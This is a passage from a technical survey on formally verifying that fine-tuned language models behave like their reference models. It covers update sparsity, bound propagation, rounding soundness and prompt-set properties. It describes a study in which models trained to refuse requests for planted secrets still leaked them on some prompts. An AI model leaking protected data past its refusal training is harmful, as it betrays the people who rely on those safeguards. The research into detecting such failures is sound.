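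Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Bfloat16 keeps about two or three significant digits, so a weight w doesn't change unless the update exceeds roughly |w|/256. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99 percent of weights receive a nonzero gradient at each training step, yet about 99 percent keep the same bfloat16 value. A more precise copy of the weights accumulates the small updates until some are large enough to change the bfloat16 value. Zhu and colleagues removed most of the sparsity by raising the learning rate. A proof about the stored bfloat16 model can still use the unchanged weights, since the difference between their old and new values is exactly zero.

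The benefit is smaller than with LoRA. If 20 percent of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix changes, the update has 3.4 million nonzero entries, about 26 times as many numbers as a rank-16 adapter. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the updates had 99.2 to 99.8 percent of the maximum possible rank on average, so the added difference can point in almost any direction. A sparse matrix product would reduce the computation in one of VeryDiff's four products by up to a factor of five.

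A verifier also can't skip many layers. Mukherjee and colleagues found that updates were similarly sparse in nearly all layers and matrices. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds more of the changes in the middle layers, but a few changed weights in the first block are enough to make the two models' values differ from there on. The gains and biases in layer normalization are an exception. They hardly change, so their terms in the difference rule are usually zero or very small.

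### Why one dominant direction isn't enough

Other researchers describe reinforcement learning updates as nearly rank 1, which seems to contradict the finding that they are full rank. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) kept only the strongest rank-1 component of each update and recovered, on average, about 99 percent of the trained models' reasoning performance.

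However, they first enlarged that piece to match the norm of the whole update. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) uses the same rescaling. In models trained with DAPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that rewards correct answers, the strongest piece had 19.3 percent of the update's norm, so the rescaling multiplied it by about five. The remaining pieces together had 98 percent of the norm, because the pieces are perpendicular and their squared norms add (0.193² + 0.981² ≈ 1). The rank-1 model gets similar test scores, but a proof about it would not cover the different model that developers would deploy.

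For supervised fine-tuning, even the weakest directions seem to matter. Cai and colleagues kept the strongest 90 percent of the directions and recovered only 46.75 percent of the tuned model's accuracy on a set of math problems.

A verifier can still use a dominant direction if it also bounds the rest of the update. It could represent the strongest directions with shared variables and enclose the others in a range. This should work best when developers use LoRA for the reinforcement learning itself. In *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that the strongest direction dominates more under LoRA than under full fine-tuning.

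### Compared with pruning and quantization

Cai and colleagues also report the average norm of the updates from several training methods, apparently using the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). For comparison, the table below includes calculated norms for pruning and quantizing a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix whose entries follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. The matrix itself has a norm of about 82.

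| Change | Norm of ΔW | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (DAPO) | 0.01 | measured |
| Rounding to bfloat16 | 0.13 | calculated |
| Pruning the smallest 5% of weights | 0.66 | calculated |
| Preference tuning (DPO) | 0.79 | measured |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 1.1 | calculated |
| Distillation on the model's own answers | 1.46 | measured |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.75 | measured |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 19 | calculated |
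| Distillation on a larger model's answers | 21.24 | measured |
| Pruning the smallest 50% of weights | 22 | calculated |

The 8-bit and 4-bit rows assume an evenly spaced grid from −0.12 to 0.12. The measured values are averages over real matrices of various sizes and come from different models, so only large differences in the table are informative. The table still suggests that supervised fine-tuning changes weights about as much as coarse quantization does, while reinforcement learning can change them less than rounding to bfloat16.

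Two updates with the same norm can have very different effects on a model's output. Rounding errors are largely unrelated to the model's task, so many of them cancel, while training favors changes that affect the output. Reinforcement learning updates are therefore not necessarily the easiest to verify.

### Lipschitz constant times update norm

The simplest global bound uses only sizes. The *Lipschitz constant* of a function is the largest factor by which it can increase the distance between two inputs. Suppose fine-tuning changes one matrix by ΔW, the vector entering that matrix has length at most R, and the rest of the network has Lipschitz constant K. The matrix adds a difference of length at most ‖ΔW‖·R, where ‖ΔW‖ is now the largest singular value, and the later layers multiply this by at most K. So

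**‖output difference‖ ≤ K · ‖ΔW‖ · R.**

If several matrices change, we can replace them one at a time and add up the bounds.

The factor ‖ΔW‖·R can be small. A normalized token with 4,096 entries has length at most √4,096 = 64, ignoring the learned gain. For the DAPO updates, the largest singular value is 19.3 percent of a norm of 0.01, or about 0.002. The update therefore changes the matrix's output by a vector of length at most 0.13, whatever the input.

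The problem is K, which is usually bounded by multiplying the constants of the separate layers. A model with 32 blocks has 64 attention and MLP layers, so a difference introduced in the first layer passes through 63 more. The table assumes that these 63 layers all have the same constant and that the rest of the first layer does not enlarge the difference.

| Constant per layer | K after 63 layers | Bound on the output difference |
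|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1.9 | 0.24 |
| 1.1 | 405 | 52 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 2 | 9.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |

With the earlier worst-case factor of about 317 for a layer with normalization, K has 158 digits.

No realistic update is small enough to offset the growth of the bound across layers. The smallest change that bfloat16 can store in a weight of 0.02 is about 0.00012. With a constant of 2 per layer, changing that one weight by this much gives a bound of about 7 × 10¹⁶.

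The product is so large because it assumes every layer stretches the difference by its maximum factor. A layer usually reaches that maximum in only a few directions, and the difference leaving one layer may not point in the worst direction for the next. The bound also does not depend on the rank of the update, so a rank-1 change and a full-rank change with the same largest singular value get the same bound.

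Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning barely changes the singular values of the weight matrices, including in models trained with DPO. Each matrix therefore has nearly the same Lipschitz constant before and after training. The two models can still behave differently, because swapping two rows of a matrix exchanges two of its outputs without changing its singular values.

### Small updates can change behavior

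The main limitation of norm-based bounds is that small updates sometimes change behavior a great deal, and better Lipschitz constants would not remove it. Cai and colleagues tracked Qwen3-8B-Base during reinforcement learning. From 5 percent of the way through training to the end, its score rose from 62.25 to 80.95 on MATH-500, a set of math problems, and from 7.5 to 28.54 on a harder competition exam. Yet the average norm they report for DAPO updates is 0.01, about a thousandth of the figure for supervised fine-tuning.

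One reason is that a language model generates each token from the ones before it, including those it has already generated. If two tokens have nearly equal logits, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs, and all the later text depends on that token. In another experiment, Cai and colleagues had a rank-1 model write the first 20 tokens of each answer and the base model write the rest. This brought the base model close to the fully trained model's performance.

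A bound that uses only an update's norm must hold for every update of that norm, including those that change the model's answers, so it can't prove equivalence for a harmless update with the same norm. Bounds that use only rank or sparsity have the same limitation. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) presents cryptographic proofs that an update has a small norm, low rank or few changed weights, but states that such proofs do not guarantee benign behavior.

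To get a tighter bound, a verifier has to use the direction of the update and the inputs in the region. Suppose A and B each have a largest singular value of 1 and the token's vector x₂ has length 64. The norms alone only show that the difference LoRA adds has length at most 64. But if the verifier can prove that Ax₂ has length at most 0.01 for every input in the region, the added difference is also at most 0.01, even if the adapter changes the model's answers a lot on other inputs.

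## Depth, context length, memory and rounding in billion-parameter models

LLaMA2-7B, a small language model by current standards, has 32 blocks, token vectors with 4,096 entries and MLPs with 11,008 neurons. Its 6.7 billion weights take 27 GB as 32-bit numbers, so a reference model and its fine-tune both fit on one graphics processor (GPU) with 80 GB of memory. Developers already spread much larger models across clusters of GPUs.

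A verifier needs less memory for the model's weights than for tracking how each value in the network depends on the inputs and on earlier approximation errors. The memory needed for this tracking grows with both the length of the text and the size of the model. The estimates for LLaMA2-7B below are derivations, not published measurements.

### How many generators a zonotope needs

With a curved activation function, a zonotope needs at least one new generator per MLP neuron for every token, so 1,000 tokens add at least 11 million generators in a block with 11,000 MLP neurons.

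For 1,000 tokens, the residual stream has 4.1 million coordinates. Right after the MLP, each new generator affects only the 4,096 coordinates of its own token, so the nonzero entries take 180 GB. The next attention layer mixes the tokens, so a generator can then affect the coordinates of other tokens. The full matrix, with 4.1 million rows and 11 million columns, takes 180 TB. Tokens in a language model attend only to earlier ones, so about half the entries remain zero, but the rest still take about 90 TB.

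Both dimensions of the matrix grow with the text, so ten times as many tokens need 100 times as much memory:

| Tokens | Residual coordinates | New generators per block | Dense matrix for one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41,000 | 110,000 | 18 GB |
| 100 | 410,000 | 1.1 million | 1.8 TB |
| 1,000 | 4.1 million | 11 million | 180 TB |
| 10,000 | 41 million | 110 million | 18 PB |

For comparison, a zonotope for the MNIST classifier with four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons needs at most 20 MB.

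VeryDiff's three zonotopes would need about five times as much memory as a single one, because the differential zonotope also stores the errors of both models. That comes to about 900 TB per block, or 29 PB after 32 blocks. Attention adds to this, since 32 heads and 1,000 tokens produce 16 million attention scores per block, and each score needs at least one generator of its own.

### Reducing the number of generators

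Zonotope tools such as DeepT limit this growth by *order reduction*, which replaces a zonotope with one that has fewer generators and contains the original. *RAZeR* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. Boxing methods keep some generators and enclose the rest in a box, which needs at most one new generator per coordinate. Absorption methods lengthen some of the kept generators until they cover the others.

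Boxing keeps each coordinate's range but loses the dependencies between coordinates. For example, let y₁ = e₁ + 0.5e₂ and y₂ = e₁ − 0.5e₂, where e₁ and e₂ lie in [−1, 1]. Both coordinates range over [−1.5, 1.5], and y₁ − y₂ = e₂ ranges over [−1, 1]. Boxing rewrites the coordinates as y₁ = 1.5e₃ and y₂ = 1.5e₄, where e₃ and e₄ vary independently over [−1, 1], so the range of y₁ − y₂ grows to [−3, 3].

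At this scale, a verifier would have to merge almost all zonotope generators into interval boxes. Keeping 10,000 dense generators in each of VeryDiff's three zonotopes takes about 490 GB. A small cluster can hold that much, but 10,000 is less than 0.1 percent of the generators that one block adds.

A calculation with random matrices shows how much precision this could lose. The matrices are 4,096 × 4,096, their entries are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 0.02, and every input ranges over [−1, 1]. The table gives the typical range of one output after several matrices in a row, with no activation functions between them.

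| Matrices | True range | Range with boxing after each matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±65 | ±65 |
| 2 | ±84 | ±4,300 |
| 4 | ±137 | ±18 million |

A transformer block also applies at least four matrices in a row: the value matrix, the output matrix and at least two in the MLP. If the input differences are at most 0.000001, the true range after four matrices is ±0.00014, but the boxed range is ±18. A verifier that boxes all of the difference at every step can therefore produce a useless bound even for a tiny update.

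The difference from a rank-16 LoRA adapter initially needs only 16,000 generators for 1,000 tokens, so a verifier could keep all of them, but the later activation functions add millions more.

### The cost of backward linear bounds

CROWN's backward pass stores one row of coefficients for each neuron it bounds. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes the procedure in detail. Luna first computes interval bounds for the whole network, which takes little computation. It then runs a backward pass for each layer with unstable neurons and uses the resulting tighter ranges to draw tighter lines around the ReLUs. Luna skips stable neurons, because the lines are exact for them, but it can't skip neurons with a curved activation function in this way.

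Bounding all 11 million MLP neurons in one block requires 11 million rows with 4.1 million coefficients each, which again take up 180 TB. But the rows don't depend on one another, so a verifier can compute them in batches, save the resulting ranges and delete the coefficients. Verification is then limited by computing time instead of memory.

Passing every row back through all the earlier blocks would be slow but possible. It takes about as much arithmetic as running the model on 180 billion tokens, which would take 1,000 GPUs about 13 hours at 50 trillion operations per second each. The verifier must also compute ranges for gates, queries, keys, values and attention scores, and bound both models and their difference, so the total time might be 15 times higher, or about a week. Existing tools would need new code for this. Luna, for example, doesn't yet support softmax or products of two varying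 quantities.

Optimizing the slopes, as o-BuFFeT does, multiplies the computation again. Running time also grows quickly with depth. In Liu and colleagues' timings, finding a safe radius on SST took about 190 times as long for a six-layer model as for a one-layer model, even with fixed planes.

### Dividing the work among GPUs

In June 2026, Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested two ways of dividing bound propagation between GPUs, both borrowed from model training. *Tensor parallelism* splits the weight matrices and the coefficient matrices so that each GPU handles one part. For their network with a billion weights, this required 13.5 GB on each of two GPUs, compared with 26.8 GB on a single GPU.

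Splitting the matrices this way makes the bounds looser in deeper networks. CROWN needs a range for the input of each ReLU, and computing tight ranges inside the split layers would require the GPUs to exchange data at every step. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval arithmetic there instead. The table shows how much the bounds differ from the single-GPU result for MNIST networks with 256 neurons per layer.

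| Layers | Largest change in lower bound | Largest change in upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00000006 | 0.00000006 |
| 4 | 5.64 | 3.98 |
| 6 | 792 | 750 |

The bounds remained sound, but going from four layers to six increased the error more than 100-fold. These trained networks showed the same kind of growth as the boxing calculation.

The second method, *fully sharded data parallelism*, splits only the stored weights. The GPUs assemble each layer's full weight matrix just before computing that layer and delete it afterward. The arithmetic doesn't change, so the bounds were identical to the last bit. In networks with 4,096 or 8,192 neurons per layer, the method reduced peak memory by 34 to 39 percent.

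More GPUs would bring diminishing returns because every GPU still holds full coefficient matrices. For LLaMA2-7B, splitting the weights could save at most 27 GB per model, compared with coefficient matrices of 180 TB. It would be better to give each GPU a copy of the weights and a different set of rows to bound. The rows are independent, so this wouldn't loosen the bounds.

In branch and bound, the optimized slopes take up most of the memory because each subproblem has its own slope for every unstable neuron and every output being bounded. For the six-layer MNIST network, the weights took 1.5 MB and the slopes about 1.5 GB, so splitting the weights across GPUs saved no memory. A vision transformer with two blocks and 0.3 MB of weights needed 1,020 MB, about 3,400 times the size of its weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin recommend splitting the slopes next, but have so far tested on only two GPUs.

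With one slope per MLP neuron, LLaMA2-7B would need 352 million slopes for 1,000 tokens, or 1.4 GB per output bound. A batch of 512 subproblems would need about 720 GB of memory. A cluster could hold that, but solving 512 subproblems achieves very little in a model of this size.

### Why splitting helps little

Halving each of the 5 input ranges of an ACAS Xu network produces 32 smaller regions. Halving the range of every pixel in an MNIST image produces about 10²³⁶ regions, and halving the range of every entry in a 4,096-entry token vector produces about 10¹²³³.

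A verifier can split only the most important input entries, but this works well only if a few of them cause most of the uncertainty. Suppose all 4,096 entries contribute equally to the width of the output bound. Halving the range of one entry then reduces the width by about 0.01 percent. Thirty rounds of splitting create about a billion regions and reduce the width by less than 0.4 percent. More hardware barely helps, because 1,000 times as many GPUs allow only about 10 more rounds. Smaller regions can also tighten the approximations inside the network, but after 30 rounds more than 99 percent of the entries still have their full range.

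Splitting on neurons has a similar problem. LLaMA2-7B has 352 million MLP activations on 1,000 tokens, so fixing the signs of 30 of them leaves nearly all the approximations unchanged. A smooth activation function also remains curved after such a split, whereas a ReLU becomes linear.

Large networks are easiest to verify when the first bound is already tight enough. In Vorobyov and Ilyushin's tests, α-CROWN proved the property for their largest convolutional network, with about 95 MB of weights, before any splitting. The difficulty depends on how many inputs vary, though, not on the number of weights. Teuber and colleagues use this in VeryDiff, which removes the generators of fixed inputs. Splitting can still work in a large model if only a few inputs vary in a region.

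### How difference bounds grow with depth

Even with unlimited memory, difference bounds grow multiplicatively from block to block, as the Lipschitz bounds did. If each block of a 32-block model multiplies the difference bound by g = 2 and adds 0.0001 for its own weight changes, the final bound is about 430,000.

The factor g also tends to rise with depth, because the models' own ranges widen and the rules for attention and gated MLPs multiply differences by those ranges. If g stays at 1.1, the 32 factors multiply to 21, but if it starts at 1.1 and grows by 10 percent per block, they multiply to about 7 × 10²¹.

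Developers can shorten this chain by fine-tuning only the last few blocks, since the difference stays at 0 up to the first changed block. If only the last four blocks change and g is 2, the final bound in this example is 0.0015 instead of 430,000. The verifier must still compute the reference model's ranges through all the earlier blocks, and if those ranges are very wide, g will be much larger than 2.

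### Proofs about real numbers, models in 16 bits

The bounds described so far apply to networks that compute with exact real numbers. Deployed language models usually round their values to 16 bits, often in the bfloat16 format, where representable numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Suppose a logit is 20.06 in the reference model and 20.07 in the updated one. Rounding changes these values to 20 and 20.125, so the difference grows from 0.01 to 0.125. A proof that the outputs differ by less than 0.1 would then hold for the exact networks but not for the deployed ones. Rounding can also affect Top-1 equivalence by making the two highest logits equal.

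Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that a verifier can correctly bound the exact network and still fail to bound the deployed one. The main problem is that a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 = 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) = 258. GPUs usually add in 32 bits, which makes such errors much smaller but doesn't remove them. The order of additions can depend on the hardware and software, and may vary between runs. *TAO* (2025) lists several causes, including *kernel fusion*, in which software combines several operations into one.

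Running the verifier at higher precision doesn't account for rounding in the deployed model, because it only describes the exact network more accurately. Rounding every interval bound outward ensures that the interval contains the exact result, but the deployed model may add the same numbers in a different order and get a sum outside the interval. Szász and colleagues know of no verifier that is sound when the order can vary. All the verifiers they tested failed on networks built to expose the problem, though these tests don't measure how often ordinary networks are affected.

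The verifier's arithmetic is a separate source of error. LeCates and Wu note that Luna, like other leading tools, computes its bounds in floating point, so its guarantees hold only up to rounding error.

### Rounding errors as large as the update

Rounding matters more for differential verification than for most robustness proofs because the difference it bounds can be so small. Let r₁ and r₂ be the errors from rounding a layer's output in the two models. The affine step's formula for the new difference then gains the term r₁ − r₂, which doesn't shrink as the update gets smaller. In bfloat16, rounding can change a value by up to 1/256 of its size, so it can change a token vector of length 64 by up to 0.25. The average reinforcement learning update considered earlier changes a matrix's output by at most 0.13 for an input of the same length. One rounding step can therefore add more to the worst-case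 bound than the update does. This comparison is a derivation, and typical rounding errors are smaller, with a length of about 0.1.

If two identical models run their operations in the same order, their rounding errors are identical and cancel. Once any weight differs, the values may round differently, so a verifier has to allow for both models' rounding errors at every step. This puts a lower limit on the ε it can prove, however small the update is.

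If developers fine-tune a model in bfloat16 and then deploy a 4-bit version, the weight change includes the quantization error, which can be much larger than the fine-tuning update. The verifier therefore has to compare the versions that will run. It can treat their stored weights as exact numbers, so only the rounding of intermediate values remains uncertain.

### Verifying the floating-point program

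Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including every rounding step. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict in 11 percent of cases and a wrong one in 3 percent, and left the rest undecided. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

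The benchmark includes cases where rounding breaks monotonicity. SoftSign(x) = x/(1 + |x|) always increases with x, but in 32-bit arithmetic its value drops from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994 when x rises from 15 to about 15.000003. DiffRNN's rule for the sigmoid also relies on monotonicity, so a proof about the deployed program would need to allow for such small drops.

Manino and colleagues also cite earlier work in which software verifiers could not prove that two matrix multiplication algorithms are equivalent for inputs larger than 10 × 10 × 10. Language models multiply matrices with thousands of rows and columns, so checking them bit by bit in this way is far from feasible.

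Adding a rounding allowance to each step of an ordinary difference bound is more practical. *TAO*, which checks whether someone else has run a network correctly, combines guaranteed error limits for each operation with tighter limits based on measurements. A differential verifier could use the guaranteed limits for r₁ and r₂, but not the measured ones, because the rounding error on an unusual input might exceed them.

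Developers can also change how the model computes. Some libraries fix the order of operations to make results reproducible, though *TAO* notes that this slows the model down and takes engineering work. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known limit. Integer sums are exact as long as they don't overflow, so their order doesn't matter. A transformer that used integers only for its matrix products would still need rounding allowances for softmax and normalization.

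## Which inputs and which property a proof about a language model can cover

When a verifier proves a property for a box around an image, every point in the box is a possible image. A language model instead reads tokens from a fixed vocabulary, with no valid inputs between one token and another.

### Balls in embedding space

A language model turns each token into a vector by looking up its row in an embedding table. Most transformer verifiers prove a property for every vector in a ball or box around the embedded prompt, but a user can produce only the table's rows by typing. If the region around each token's vector contains no other row, the proof covers only one real prompt, and running both models once on that prompt would check the property exactly. A larger region may contain other tokens' vectors, though not necessarily those of tokens a person would swap in. If the proof fails, the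 counterexample may be a vector that matches no token.

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this mismatch the embedding gap. They turned whole sentences into single vectors and verified small classifiers that take those vectors as input, for example to recognize when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. Usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in a verified region correspond to real sentences. Small balls around sentence vectors were easier to verify than large ones but captured fewer unseen rewordings. Boxes drawn around the vectors of generated rewordings were easier to verify than the balls and captured more of them. These boxes can still include sentences with a different meaning. For example, when they asked the chatbot Vicuna to rephrase a question about being human, one result was a question about whether the listener enjoys conversation.

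These boxes don't carry over directly to a fine-tune. If fine-tuning changes the transformer that produces the sentence vectors, the same box contains different sentences before and after. The problem is smaller with token embeddings, because developers who use LoRA usually leave the embedding table unchanged. If they do change it, the two models have different vectors for the same token, so the difference between the models no longer starts at 0. The verifier then has to define its input region by tokens.

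### Too many prompts to list

LLaMA2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000ⁿ prompts of n tokens. A computer that checked a million prompts per second would need about a year for n = 3 and about 4 × 10³¹ years for n = 10.

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier that only queries the model needs, in the worst case, a number of queries proportional to the number of prompts. A verifier that reads the weights may do better on a particular model, but it has no good worst-case guarantee either. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* shows that, for a simplified kind of transformer, verification over all strings is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that it can require memory exponential in the size of the transformer. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that practical verification needs sets of prompts whose structure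 the verifier can exploit.

### Substitutions, templates and grammars

The simplest structured set is defined by a list of allowed replacements for each word. In a typical definition, from *S-GBT* (2026), the set contains every sentence formed by keeping each word or replacing it with one of its k nearest neighbors in embedding space. A 20-word sentence with 8 alternatives per word has 9²⁰, or about 10¹⁹, versions. Ataei's algorithm finds the exact worst case over such a set in polynomial time for a single attention head, but a proof about a whole model requires an enclosure.

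One option is to enclose the nine possible vectors at each position in a box, which in LLaMA2-7B can vary in all 4,096 coordinates. Another is a zonotope that starts at the original word and has one generator for the step to each alternative. It needs 8 generators per position, or 160 for the sentence, while the box needs up to 81,920. The zonotope can be wider than the box in individual coordinates, so a verifier would do best to keep both. Splitting is also more effective here than for a ball, because fixing one word removes 8 of the 160 generators and repeated splitting eventually reaches single prompts, which the verifier can check by running both models.

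Templates and grammars describe sets of prompts in which whole phrases vary. If the set is small enough, developers can test every prompt. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) did this for models fine-tuned with LoRA. Feng and Stiller trained 16-character secrets into Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, then trained the models to refuse requests for them. Their grammar had four slots with eight choices each, or 8⁴ = 4,096 prompts per secret. Of 48 pairs of a secret and a fine-tuned model, 18 never leaked the secret and 30 leaked it on at least one prompt.

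Testing a random 256 of the 4,096 prompts would have found no leak in an expected 41 percent of the 30 leaking pairs. If none of the 256 leaked, up to 46 of the 4,096 could still leak, at 95 percent confidence.

Testing every prompt also avoids the gap between real-number proofs and 16-bit models, because it runs the deployed program. The result holds only for that way of running it. When Feng and Stiller processed prompts in batches of eight instead of one at a time, one of the 48 verdicts changed. Testing every prompt would also give the exact largest difference between a reference model and its fine-tune on the listed prompts. But ten slots with eight choices each give about a billion prompts, so larger grammars need a method that covers many prompts without running each one.

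Feng and Stiller also found a polynomial-time algorithm for restricted models in which every layer but the last attends only to nearby tokens, and the last has a single head that attends to the whole prompt. The algorithm works for any set of prompts that a finite automaton can describe. It clears the head's denominator, as Ataei's fixed-query algorithm does, and maximizes the resulting sum step by step. The problem is co-NP-complete for models with two layers that attend to the whole prompt, even for templates and one head per layer.

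Sampling can handle larger sets but gives a weaker result. *Lumos* (2025) provides a language for describing prompt sets as graphs, draws random prompts from them and computes a statistical bound on how often the model behaves as desired. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies robustness to word substitutions from 1,000 reworded samples per input. Neither method rules out a rare prompt on which a fine-tune behaves differently.

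### Why tighter difference bounds don't help with Top-1 equivalence

Developers fine-tune a model to change its outputs, so the fine-tuned model will not be equivalent to the original on every prompt. Even for pruned networks, Teuber and colleagues consider Top-1 equivalence over large input regions typically impossible, because pruning always changes some decisions.

Top-1 equivalence also benefits little from differential verification, even on a small region. Suppose the reference model scores class k above class j by a lead of m ≥ 0. If a verifier proves that this lead changes by at most c between the two models, the updated model's lead is at least m − c. But Top-1 equivalence assumes only that m ≥ 0, so the verifier can prove only that the new lead is at least −c. This doesn't rule out a switch to class j, however small c is.

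Teuber and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limitation of differential verification, whatever kind of bounds it uses. The exception is when the reference model's own ranges are enough to prove that m is at least c throughout the region. This exception should rarely matter, because the updated model's ranges are then usually good enough to prove its choice directly. In their tests on pruned MNIST networks, VeryDiff proved 885 cases of Top-1 equivalence with the differential zonotope and 895 without it. On networks that were also retrained, the counts were 1,401 and 1,433. Computing the differential zonotope slowed VeryDiff down, which left less time for splitting.

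### Agreement where the reference model is confident

Teuber and colleagues therefore propose a weaker property, *δ-Top-1 equivalence*. If the reference model gives its top class a probability of at least δ on an input in the region, the other model must choose the same class. The threshold δ is at least ½.

To use this in a linear program, they replace the softmax with a linear condition. If class i has probability at least δ, then (1 − δ)·exp(zᵢ) is at least δ times the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all other classes, and so at least δ·exp(zⱼ) for each one. Taking logarithms gives

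**zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ ln(δ/(1 − δ)) for every other class j.**

For δ = 0.9, the right side is ln 9, or about 2.20, so the reference model's lead m is at least that large. The updated model still ranks class i first if the lead changes by less than this amount. Difference bounds become useful because the property requires a larger lead from the reference model than from the updated one.

Athavale and colleagues, who study one network with two inputs, relax the condition further. They require agreement only when both predictions are confident, because the original condition could fail even for networks that seem secure. Applied to two models, the relaxed condition doubles the change that a proof can tolerate, because a violation has to turn a lead of 2.20 into a deficit of 2.20. This condition would suit a system that sends uncertain outputs to a person for review. The limits in the table follow from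 the linear condition.

| Property | Change in lead must stay below, δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 equivalence | no positive limit is enough | no positive limit is enough |
| Agreement where the reference model is confident | 2.20 | 4.60 |
| Agreement where both models are confident | 4.39 | 9.19 |

Teuber and colleagues tested δ-Top-1 equivalence on small networks that classify particle jets from CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The networks had 16 inputs, 5 classes and two or four hidden layers with 20 to 80 ReLUs each. The team pruned 10 to 50 percent of the neurons and retrained the networks for up to one epoch. The input regions were boxes of up to 3 standard deviations in every input, much larger than the usual boxes around single images.

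Of 1,600 questions, 1,427 had counterexamples. The accuracy of some pruned networks had fallen from about 75 percent to below 40 percent, so many confident disagreements were to be expected. VeryDiff proved 77 of the remaining cases and α,β-CROWN proved 18. On the cases that both proved, VeryDiff was faster by a median factor of 324.5.

VeryDiff proved 73 cases without the differential zonotope, so most of that lead doesn't come from it. The differential zonotope did speed up some proofs, by a factor of up to 677 at δ = 0.99. Its benefit shrank as δ approached 1, where the property covers so few inputs that it is easier to prove anyway.

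### Confidence over a large vocabulary

The linear condition is nearly exact for a few classes but very weak for a large vocabulary. With δ = 0.9 and five classes, it can hold when the top class has a probability of only 0.69. With 128,000 tokens, it can hold when the top token has a probability of 0.007 percent, because 127,999 tokens that each trail by 2.20 together have nearly all the probability. A proof would remain sound, but the verifier would have to show agreement on many inputs for which the reference model isn't confident.

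This is fixable. The exact condition,

zᵢ − ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) ≥ ln(δ/(1 − δ)), with the sum over all other tokens j,

describes a convex set, so a convex solver could use it directly. A cheaper option is to add one more linear condition. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so with n tokens, zᵢ must exceed the average of the other logits by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)) + ln(n − 1). For 128,000 tokens and δ = 0.9, that is about 14. Both fixes are derivations, not features of VeryDiff.

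VeryDiff also solves a separate linear program for every ordered pair of classes, which is 20 programs for five classes but about 16 billion when the classes are 128,000 tokens. In a narrow set of prompts, only a few tokens can be the reference model's confident choice, but each still needs 127,999 programs.

A more basic limitation is that language models often don't assign a high probability to any one next token. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) found that it takes, on average, the three most likely tokens from Google's Gemma model to reach a total probability of 0.9. At many positions, then, no single token reaches 0.9, so the property does not constrain the output there.

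The property also assumes that the reference model is trustworthy, which makes sense for pruning. But if developers fine-tune a model to refuse dangerous requests, they want to change the reference model's confident answers to those requests, so they would have to restrict the property to prompts whose answers should stay the same.

### One-sided and conditional properties

For prompts whose answers should change, developers can restrict the direction of the change. Let P be a set of prompts and y a listed text that the model should not produce, such as a password. A one-sided property requires

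**p₂(y | x) − p₁(y | x) ≤ τ for every prompt x in P,**

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the reference and updated models give to y. A fine-tune that lowers this probability from 0.4 to 0.001 satisfies the property, although it is far from equivalent to the reference model.

Every improvement in the difference bound helps with this property, which is not true of Top-1 equivalence. The following bounds are derivations. If y is a single token, the rule for changes in attention weights also applies to its probability, because both come from a softmax. Let r be the largest amount by which fine-tuning can raise y's logit relative to any other token's. Then p₂ is at most p₁·eʳ, so the probability rises by at most p₁(eʳ − 1). With r = 0.1 and p₁ at most 0.001, the rise is at most about 0.0001. Without any limit on p₁, it is at most 0.025.

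A limit on how much fine-tuning can raise the probability of a leak does not limit the reference model's own leak probability. Feng and Stiller instead define an absolute property of a single model, which holds if the probability of a leak is at most τ for every prompt in a given set. The two kinds of property can be combined. If one proof shows that the reference model leaks with probability at most 0.001 and another shows that fine-tuning adds at most 0.0002, the updated model leaks with probability at most 0.0012.

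Feng and Stiller's property is broader because it counts every output that a checking program classifies as a leak, which can include paraphrases and encoded versions. But this makes the leak probability hard to compute even for one prompt, since it is a sum over all the texts that the model might generate. They prove that computing it exactly is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem. The probability of one listed text is a product of next-token probabilities, which a single run of the model provides. A property about listed texts is therefore much easier to check, but it doesn't cover paraphrases that aren't on the list.

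Developers can also combine properties. They might require agreement on a grammar of ordinary questions wherever the reference model is confident, and a one-sided limit on a grammar of requests for the secret.

### From one token to a whole text

The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it, so small changes add up. If fine-tuning changes each token's log-probability by at most 0.01, the log-probability of a 500-token text can change by 5, and its probability by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. A text with a probability of one in a million could rise to about one in 7,000. To guarantee that the probability of a 500-token text rises by at most 10 percent, a verifier would have to bound the change in each token's log-probability by 0.00019.

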